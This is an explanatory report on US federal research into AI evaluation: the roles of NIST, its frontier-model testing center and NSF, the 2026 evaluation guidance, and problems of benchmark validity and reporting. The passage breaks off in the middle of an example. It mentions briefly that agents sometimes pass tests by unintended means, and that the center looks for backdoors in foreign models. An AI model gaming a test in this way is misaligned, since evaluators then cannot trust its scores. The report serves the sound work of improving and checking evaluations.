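# Federal research on AI evaluation in the United States: methods, standards and use through NIST and NSF

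## What is an AI evaluation, and which federal agencies study how to do it?

An AI evaluation is a planned procedure that produces evidence about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, how it behaves, or how it affects people. Developers evaluate their systems before release, and customers and governments do so before they rely on them. Researchers also study how to evaluate AI well, and in the United States two federal agencies in particular work on this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research, mostly at universities.

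For example, in an evaluation that NIST published in February 2026, 22 large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text replies) answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A rule marked each answer right or wrong, and each model's score was its share of right answers. NIST's *New Report*, the notice that accompanied the results, compares some of the models and gives a margin of error for each score, so that readers can judge which did better and how confident to be in that judgment.

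The *model* is the trained program. An AI *system* is the model plus what is built around it, such as a chat window, a search tool and a filter for dangerous requests, and it may perform quite differently from the model alone. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. The *evaluator* is whoever picks the benchmark, runs it and draws the conclusion. That can be the company that built the model, a customer, an independent tester or a government office.

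Most of the difficulty in evaluation lies in drawing conclusions from the results. A score of 80% on GPQA-Diamond would describe a model's performance on those questions on that occasion, but someone choosing a model for a chemistry laboratory wants to know how it performs more broadly. NIST points out that two models can differ clearly on a benchmark's own questions without differing clearly across the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark labels can also be a poor guide to what is hard for models. The GPQA-Diamond questions came with difficulty labels from their writers, but these were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and models, or perhaps the labels were wrong to begin with.

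Problems of this kind belong to *measurement science*, or metrology, the study of how to measure validly and state the uncertainty of the result. NIST has long applied it to physical quantities such as mass and time, and is trying to do the same for AI systems, which behave much less predictably.

NIST groups benchmarks and other ways of checking an AI system under the term *TEVV*, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. For example, a hospital's AI note-taker could pass verification by filing every note in the required format, but fail validation if doctors who use it end up with inaccurate records.

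The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a *standard* as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of NIST webinar slides from 2026, uses this definition and separates standards from the voluntary guidelines that agencies publish on their own. Neither wide use nor publication by NIST is enough to make a test such as GPQA-Diamond a standard in this sense, though people often apply the word to any popular test.

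### Who does what

NIST conducts measurement research, publishes voluntary guidance and brings together interested companies, researchers and agencies. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license a model or fine a company for ignoring its advice. Its authority for this work comes partly from Congress. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs the agency to develop a framework for managing AI risks and to support technical standards. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also instructs it to establish testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems before wider use.

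Two parts of NIST do most of this work. The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) has the longer record. A chart in NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* traces the agency's evaluations from fingerprint matching in the 1960s through speech recognition, machine translation and face recognition. ITL's current AI program focuses on whether a system is trustworthy enough to deploy. It also coordinates the government's participation in AI standards work.

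The newer part is a center that tests the most advanced commercial models, currently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST Director, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. Leading developers voluntarily let it help evaluate their most capable models before release. It has six teams, which work on agent security, chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, comparing frontier models, AI in real use, and partnerships. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending email. None of the teams was hiring when NIST updated the page on September 30, 2026.

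CAISI also leads an interagency task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), according to NIST's slides for its advisory committee (NIST, 2026). The task force includes the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The idea is that weapons chemists and virologists at those agencies understand the dangers in an AI model's answers better than computer scientists at NIST do.

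The work of ITL and CAISI overlaps. They published the GPQA-Diamond analysis together, and both study AI in real use. ITL does so through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. CAISI's Applied Systems team conducts field tests and studies of *uplift*, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what similar people achieve without one. As a rough guide, CAISI handles national security and competition with foreign models, and ITL handles trust in AI across ordinary uses.

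NSF funds researchers who may develop better tests, and it supports the equipment they need. For example, it supports the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computing power, data and models. NSF does not write standards or test commercial models for the government. The Department of Energy, which owns a network of national laboratories, is a third federal agency involved and shares some assignments with NSF.

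Standards come from private and international bodies. Much of the work on AI standards takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. NIST staff contribute research and draft text there, but NIST describes US agencies in the webinar slides as one group of stakeholders among many. A method that NIST favors becomes a standard only if the members of such a body agree to adopt it.

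### Three names for one center

The government announced the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, in November 2023. Days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order directing NIST to write guidelines on generative AI and make testing environments available. The institute's early guidance dealt with harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists a draft, AI 800-1, that advised developers on managing the risk of others deliberately misusing their models.

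President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, Lutnick directed it to write guidance on testing and improving the security of AI systems.

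The current mandate, which NIST sets out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has six points. CAISSI is to:

- develop guidelines on the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
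- assess American and adversary AI systems, the spread of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- work with other agencies on evaluation methods and on the tests themselves;
- represent US interests abroad, including against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

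The last point is an unusual task for a testing body, and it is relevant to reading the several comparisons of American and Chinese models that the center has published. NIST's news list for the center includes assessments of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese companies. Still, the testing appears to have changed less than the mandate. The same list records joint work with the British government's AI institute under both of the center's names, and the center's work has continued to rely on voluntary access to developers' models.

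The third name came from President Trump's campaign against the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the campaign to July 2025, when Trump complained that he could not stand the term. On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations that American documents would switch to "Super Intelligence", or SI. A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which requires executive agencies to make the change as far as the law permits.

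Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI) defines SI as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Superintelligence ordinarily means an intellect beyond the best human minds. The statutory definition of AI covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set, so a spam filter probably qualifies. Existing laws keep the term "artificial intelligence", according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

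Giella found both terms still in use on federal websites in early December. NIST's careers page was already using the name CAISSI by September 30, the day after the order. This report keeps the term "AI", since the new term covers the same systems, and calls the center CAISSI regardless of date, except in titles and quotations.

NIST has also changed how it numbers its documents, which can confuse anyone searching for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the known attacks on machine-learning systems, is numbered NIST AI 100-2e2025. NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition on November 9 as SP (Special Publication) 2400-102e2026. The SP 2400 series appears to succeed the "NIST AI" series, but the old and new numbers do not always correspond. For example, SP 2400-801 is about uplift, whereas AI 800-1 was the safety institute's draft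 on misuse.

### What the Action Plan assigned

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, is the most specific statement of what the administration wants from federal evaluation research. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, hosts an unofficial copy of the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's section "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" recommends five actions.

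NIST, including CAISI, is to publish guidelines and resources to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves, for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. NIST, NSF, the Department of Energy and the other federal science agencies share the lead in supporting "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models". CAISI is to host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers share what they have learned about building evaluations.

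The plan assigns the testbeds to NSF and the Department of Energy. Researchers would use these secure, real-world settings to pilot new systems and bring them to market. The plan mentions agriculture, transportation and healthcare delivery as possible fields. Its fifth action is for the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium to establish new measurement science. The consortium included more than 290 outside organizations by March 2026.

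These are White House recommendations, not statutes. None of the five specifies an amount of funding, and only the twice-yearly meetings have a schedule. The recommendations give each agency its usual role, with NIST responsible for the guidelines and NSF for part of the research and for investment in facilities. The White House mentions regulators only in the introduction to the five actions, where it suggests that they should "over time" explore using evaluations to apply existing law. If they do, a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration could give a test method legal force, which NIST has no power to do.

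The plan also directs CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. NIST is to lead efforts in particular industries to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, is to work with CAISI and NSF on a program to make AI systems easier to understand, control and defend against attack.

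The number of assignments depends on who counts them and how. In the webinar slides, NIST lists 31 actions for it to lead and 15 to support, while the slides for its advisory committee describe NIST as "directly named in over 25 actions". CAISI counts 17 assignments of its own.

### The evaluation documents of 2026

Much of NIST's work on evaluation in 2026 went into five documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, which is written mainly for technical staff who run benchmarks. The GPQA-Diamond example comes from AI 800-3, a statistical report. AI 800-4, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and a literature review to identify the problems of monitoring a system after its release.

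The other two came later in the year. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced AI 200-2. AI 200-2 offers organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, as explained in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened SP 2400-801 for comment just before Thanksgiving.

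All five documents are voluntary, and none is a standard in ISO's sense. The two finished ones report research. The three that give evaluators guidance are drafts, so the set does not yet include settled federal advice on how to run a benchmark. NIST does not appear to have finalized AI 800-2 in the eight months since its comment period closed.

| Document | Subject | Date of issue | Latest known status, December 2026 |
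|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Running and reporting automated benchmark tests of language models | January 30, 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed March 31, 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical models for benchmark scores and their uncertainty | February 19, 2026 | Final |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Challenges in monitoring AI systems after deployment | March 2026 | Final |
| NIST AI 200-2 | The TEVV-Athlon method for designing custom assessments | August 7, 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed October 6, 2026 |
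| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | November 24, 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open to February 22, 2027 |

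## What would make AI evaluation a science?

When two laboratories measure the temperature of the same water, they expect to get the same number, within an error that each can state. They can expect this because physicists agreed on what temperature is and anchored its scale to events that anyone can reproduce, such as water freezing, and because laboratories calibrate their thermometers by checking them against a reference standard that has itself been calibrated. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes *traceability* as an unbroken chain of such calibrations leading to a recognized standard, with an uncertainty for each stage. Laboratories also test reference materials, which are samples with known properties, and compare their results. If a result looks surprising, someone repeats the measurement.

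AI evaluation has some of the elements of a science. It has many measuring instruments, in this case benchmarks, but researchers have validated very few of them. Statistical methods for reporting uncertainty exist, though most benchmark papers leave them out. Replication should be easier than in chemistry because anyone with access to a model can ask it the same questions again, but published results rarely include the settings needed to do so.

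AI evaluation mostly lacks defined quantities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 79 of the safety benchmarks it reviewed (38%) based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. AI evaluation also has no real equivalent of a reference material. The closest thing is a shared test set, a resource NIST has curated for decades. Unlike a physical reference, a public test set can become unreliable through contamination, because its questions may end up in the data on which developers train the next model. Comparisons between laboratories are rare. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes current measurements of AI risk as generally lacking standardization, repeatability and precision.

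### Open questions in AI measurement

NIST's center for testing advanced AI, then called CAISI, published its own list of questions the field needs to answer. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, groups 21 questions under three headings and describes the selection as non-exhaustive.

Eleven of the questions are about validity. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of claiming that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy on math problems. The center asks how test designers can establish construct validity, and how they should define and measure something as loose as "AI-driven productivity". It also asks about *generalization*, or whether a result holds beyond the test, including how well evaluations before release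 predict a system's usefulness and risks afterward. Other questions are about building benchmarks, such as how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt. The last two, about new instruments, are whether a model's written reasoning or internal activity can give more reliable measurements than its answers alone, and when evaluators can trust one model to grade another.

Six questions about interpreting results cover uncertainty, comparison with people or non-AI tools, comparison between models, and what an evaluator should report. The center also wants a way to resolve conflicts between benchmarks, which matters to any buyer who finds that two tests rank the same models differently.

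The remaining four questions are about measurement in the field. The center asks how to measure changes in real outcomes over time, including whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work in biology. It also asks how to measure the effect of safeguards, track long exchanges between people and AI systems, and involve users, subject experts and the public in assessments.

None of the 21 questions is about reference materials or about having several laboratories test the same model and compare results. These omissions are surprising for a measurement agency, but it may be reasonable to leave both topics for later while the team is still asking what its tests measure.

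### Testing the claim that a model "reasons well in mathematics"

Suppose a developer claims that its new model reasons well in mathematics. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend a framework from the social sciences for examining such claims. It separates the broad idea people have in mind, the evaluator's explicit definition, the instrument that applies that definition, and the resulting measurements. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from 2021, can serve as the instrument here. It is far too easy for today's leading models, but its makers explained their choices fairly well, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used it as a worked example in *Measuring what Matters*.

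The first problem is defining the concept to be measured. Philosophers, cognitive scientists, educators and benchmark developers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is. The MATH benchmark was meant to measure "problem-solving abilities", as Wallach and colleagues point out, while FrontierMath was meant to reflect what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A customer who reads that a model "reasons well" may picture a research assistant when the developer was thinking of schoolwork.

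Next, the evaluator needs a definition that connects the idea to something observable. One definition might be that a model reasons mathematically if it solves unfamiliar word problems through a series of valid steps. The evaluator then has to decide whether to count correct final answers or correct steps, since the two can give different results. According to Wallach and colleagues, benchmark makers usually complete only part of this work and confuse defining the concept with choosing the problems. The GSM8K paper does better than most. It describes the problems as grade-school math using basic arithmetic, and attributes their difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. But the benchmark doesn't measure the two separately, so its scores can't distinguish a model that misreads a sentence from one that can't reason.

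The items are a sample of all the questions that would fit the definition, and that sample can be unrepresentative. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues warn that scores on these questions would not predict performance on larger numbers. GSM8K's makers avoided the problem by having people write new questions from varied prompts. Even so, models did significantly worse when other researchers tested them on new, similar questions, probably because of contamination.

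The items may also require abilities nobody meant to test. The ADeLe Team, a research group that labels questions by the abilities they demand, compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks meant to measure with what their questions require. It rated the construct validity of Omni-Math, another mathematics benchmark, at 33%. Nine of the 14 scored zero, which suggests the rating is strict.

GSM8K counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the stored one. A model that reasons properly but makes a multiplication error gets no credit, while one that reaches the right number by bad logic gets full credit. GSM8K's developers recognized the problem of arithmetic errors and gave their own model a calculator, but they did not make it part of the benchmark, so two laboratories can get different scores from the same model depending on whether they provide one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability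 Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns evaluators not to confuse the criterion (here, good reasoning) with the metric (the share of exact matches). Anyone who does so can no longer ask whether the metric suits the purpose. That question matters here because Wallach and colleagues cite research in which math scores rose and fell with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data.

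A score of 95% would support the narrow conclusion that, under those settings, the model correctly answers nearly all grade-school word problems like these. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for that purpose, but want more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning. Concluding that the model "reasons well in mathematics" is a generalization that needs its own evidence. The developer could test the model on harder problems and other branches of mathematics, or on the work a customer wants done.

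Saying that a model did "well" also requires a comparison. Evaluators judge a model's score against a *baseline*, which could be the score of another model or of people who took the same test. A score of 95% would be less impressive if most twelve-year-olds got 97%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for evaluators to report how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Under the standard, evaluators without a human baseline should explain why.

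Such details can change a result considerably. The independent evaluator METR rates models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR sets each task's length to the average time of the people who succeeded at it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis and found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%, with no change in the models' performance.

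### What published evaluations leave out

Bean and colleagues provide the best evidence on how benchmark designers work. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, the experts recorded how the designers had defined what they wanted to measure, chosen the questions, scored the answers and justified their claims.

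| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Took items only from datasets that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Took some items from such datasets | a further 27.0% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
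| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Most papers had a single primary reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Still, reviewers are unlikely to have missed enough error bars to change the overall finding about how papers report uncertainty.

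A benchmark may be valid even if its paper doesn't argue for its validity, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of the benchmarks. If the benchmarks are labeled accurately, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. In a separate analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

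One of their cases is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

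Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between reasoning and knowledge might also arise because some models are better at everything, which would make all capability rankings look alike. Their analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability, so it is stronger evidence that these benchmarks fail to separate the two concepts than that the concepts are the same.

Even a valid benchmark is of limited use if readers can't tell how a score was produced. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that puts public results into one format and flags missing information. They applied it to about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The missing settings were usually the limit on answer length (absent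 in 95.6% of cases) and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are (93.9%).

On 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both developers and independent evaluators had published results, developers reported none of the basic settings and independent evaluators reported 16.6% of them. Reuel and colleagues also looked for information about each benchmark, including its goals, intended uses and known limitations, and found 10.7% of it for the median benchmark. Some evaluators may have recorded these details without publishing them, but readers can't use unpublished information.

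The study is also the closest thing to a check on whether laboratories' results agree. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several had, the rate of disagreement depends on what is counted. Scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold in 7.2% of those pairs, but in 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where several organizations had reported on the same metric. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of these disagreements may be due to chance. AI evaluation lacks the regular comparisons between laboratories that would show which ones are.

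Better reporting would also help with validity. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for each question, because total scores hide the evidence on what a benchmark measures. Desai's team had to use about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips to collect such data, which it has now released.

### Can AI abilities be measured like temperature?

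Some researchers want AI evaluation to have stable scales, as physics does. Their best argument is that the current scales change depending on which models are tested. Analysts often infer abilities from the pattern of scores across a group of models. But as the ADeLe Team explains, if every model in the group has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability causes no differences in scores, so the analysis can't detect it. One such study found three underlying abilities in language models, another found two, and a third found one.

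The team's alternative, ADeLe, fixes 18 abilities in advance and has a written rubric for rating how much of each a question demands. For each ability, an evaluator plots a model's success rate against the level of demand and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time, assuming the question's other demands are lower. In an example from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), one model scores 4.3 on a knowledge scale.

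These profiles predict performance fairly well. The ADeLe Team used them to forecast which questions each of 15 models would get right on unfamiliar tasks. The forecasts scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, hopes a formal theory of measurement would go further by letting regulators connect AI evaluations with the risk analysis engineers already use.

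Wallach and colleagues see AI evaluation as a social-science problem. Concepts such as fairness and reasoning are abstract, people disagree about what they mean, and there is no agreed set of right answers to check measurements against. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers for the same reasons. An instrument that works in one setting may also fail in another, so evaluators have to revalidate it in each new setting. Wallach's team gives the example of a test for text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might object that the test's definition of demeaning text omits a familiar pattern, in which they are called "inspirational". Calibrating the test would not reveal this omission, because the fault is in the definition.

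One reply is that established measurement depends on agreement too. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many scales and units rest on consensus, not on ground truth. This is a good answer to the claim that a contested concept can't be measured at all, but a weaker answer to the worry about context. Once physicists have agreed on a unit of mass, a block of steel has the same mass in any laboratory, whereas a definition of demeaning text that suits one country may not suit another.

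The speed of AI progress is another obstacle. METR's time horizon uses a unit everyone understands, hours, but its test tasks had to change as models improved. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR had to build longer ones. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

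The unit isn't uniform either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

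Supporters of stable scales can answer that an imperfect unit is still useful if someone measures the imperfection. Fithian's curve converts human time into difficulty for AI, which is a kind of calibration. The trend also seems more reliable than the individual readings. ErnestScribbler found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With ADeLe, evaluators could replace old questions with harder ones and keep the scales. Whether this works for today's agents is an open question, since ADeLe's published tests cover models from early 2025 and before, and its creators are calling for newer versions.

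NIST took a middle position early on. *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft for a workshop, expressed doubt that any single metric could meaningfully measure all of AI. The agency planned to do basic metrology research anyway, and to build separate evaluations for the uses where the need was greatest. That still seems right, because an evaluator can write down a definition, publish the settings and ask another laboratory to repeat the test, whether or not "reasoning" ever becomes a quantity like temperature.

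## How should a benchmark evaluation be run and reported?

NIST's most detailed advice on benchmark evaluations is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft in January 2026. In an automated evaluation, a script or another model grades the answers, so an evaluator can run thousands of questions without paying people to grade the results. NIST considers these tests especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but accepts that they can't serve every purpose.

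The draft has nine practices, each of which guards against a different error. They are grouped into three stages: deciding what to test, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of AI researchers sent to NIST in March, discusses nearly all of the practices.

| Practice | Error it guards against |
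|---|---|
| 1.1 Define the objective | Running a test first and deciding afterwards what it showed |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Using a well-known test that measures something else, or that is too easy to separate the models |
| 2.1 Design the protocol | Comparing scores that came from different prompts, tools or budgets |
| 2.2 Write the evaluation code | Losing track of which version of a test produced which score |
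| 2.3 Run the test and track results | Being unable to explain or reproduce a score later |
| 2.4 Debug the evaluation | Blaming or crediting a model for a fault in the test |
| 3.1 Analyze the results statistically | Treating a chance difference as a real one |
| 3.2 Share details and data | Leaving readers to take a score on trust |
| 3.3 Report qualified claims | Claiming more than the test supports |

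The subject of practice 2.2 is an inference from later international guidance, which follows the draft's order and covers code at that point.

The draft still appears to be the latest version under any publication number. A final version may well be published in the newer SP 2400 series, as NIST's November draft on uplift was.

### Choosing what to test

The objective affects every later decision. A company choosing a model as an office assistant wants to know how it typically performs. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack may want to know the most it can do, and someone putting a model in charge of payments may care most about its worst mistakes. NIST's draft calls measuring worst-case behavior an emerging practice, meaning evaluators have not yet settled on it.

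The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, also gives advice on this stage in *Best Practice*, a guide completed in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organizations built. In one of its examples, a company wants a model to screen job applicants. If the company worries about missing strong candidates, the evaluator should measure how many of them the model finds. If it worries about wasting interviews, the evaluator should measure how many of the model's picks are qualified. The choice matters because the same model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

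Evaluators should then survey the available benchmarks and, where possible, read the questions themselves. A *saturated* benchmark, on which all the leading models score near the top, won't help anyone choose between them. Evaluators should also consider whether to automate the grading at all. The network warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score. For example, a script can check whether a legal answer cites a real statute, but not whether the advice is sound.

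### Choices that move a score

The *protocol* is everything the evaluator does to get from a question to a score. NIST gives four principles for designing one: make results comparable, reflect real use, control the cost, and optimize the model's performance where the objective calls for it. These principles can conflict. For example, giving every model the same prompt helps make results comparable, but a prompt that suits one model may confuse another, whose low score would then be weak evidence of what it can do.

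The network deals with this conflict by treating grading separately from the earlier steps. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers in the same way. Whether they should also standardize the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To find out what a model is capable of, they may need to adjust both for each model, which is called *elicitation*.

An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those questions, so the score may overstate the model's performance. The network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back for the final run.

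The number of attempts can matter even more than the prompt. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If the evaluator allows five attempts and passes the agent when any of them succeeds, its average score rises from 70% to 99.8%. If all five must succeed, the score falls to 17%. The first rule might suit a programmer who can automatically test five versions of a program and keep one that works. The second is closer to what a company needs from an agent that issues refunds.

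Tools also change what a score means. A model with a search engine can look up facts that it would otherwise have to recall, and an agent depends on the software that passes its commands to other programs and returns the results. The same model may also perform worse on one hosting service than on another, because some hosts compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in. The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

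Users can choose how much most current models reason before answering, and more reasoning generally improves results but costs more. Evaluators also limit the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In British tests that the network cites, higher token limits led to higher success rates on cyber tasks. An agent may fail because it ran out of tokens, so a report should give the limit alongside the score.

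The remaining step is grading. A rule, such as an exact match with a stored answer, costs little to apply and grades the same answer the same way every time, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. People can judge open-ended work, but this takes time and money, and they disagree with each other. A grading model is faster than a person and more flexible than a rule, but it makes systematic mistakes. The network advises giving the model a detailed *rubric*, a written guide to what each grade requires, and checking its grades against human judgments on a representative sample.

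Scoring decisions can have large effects even when the model doesn't change. For example, METR's time horizons rose by 28–47% once ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts. The Princeton University study tested whether agents could tell when they were likely to fail. Some tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had errors in the answer key, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

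Agents sometimes pass a test by unintended means, so evaluators review transcripts, the records of what an agent did, before trusting a score.

### A small evaluation, from objective to report

A state benefits agency, for example, might consider a trial in which caseworkers ask a model about the rules for food aid and check every answer. The evaluator wants to help the agency decide whether to start the trial, so they define the quantity of interest as the share of routine English-language questions that the model answers correctly when it has the agency's manual.

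The agency already tests new staff with a set of 400 questions. It has never published them, so contamination is unlikely. The evaluator reads a sample, confirms that the questions resemble what caseworkers ask, and divides the set into 4 for first experiments, 296 for tuning and 100 for the final test.

In a small trial run, several of the model's wrong answers quote last year's income limits. The evaluator finds that the setup had supplied an old manual and replaces the manual. The model also tends to explain the rules at length without saying whether the applicant qualifies, so the evaluator rewrites the prompt to ask for a clear answer first. Another model grades the answers using a rubric. Two caseworkers together regrade 40 answers from the tuning set and disagree with the grading model on two of them.

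The evaluator then fixes the settings and runs the final test five times. In the first run, which represents a caseworker asking once, the model gets 83 of the 100 questions right. It gets the same 71 questions right in all five runs.

A poor report of this result might read:

> Model A is 83% accurate on benefits questions and is ready for caseworkers to use.

A sound one would be longer:

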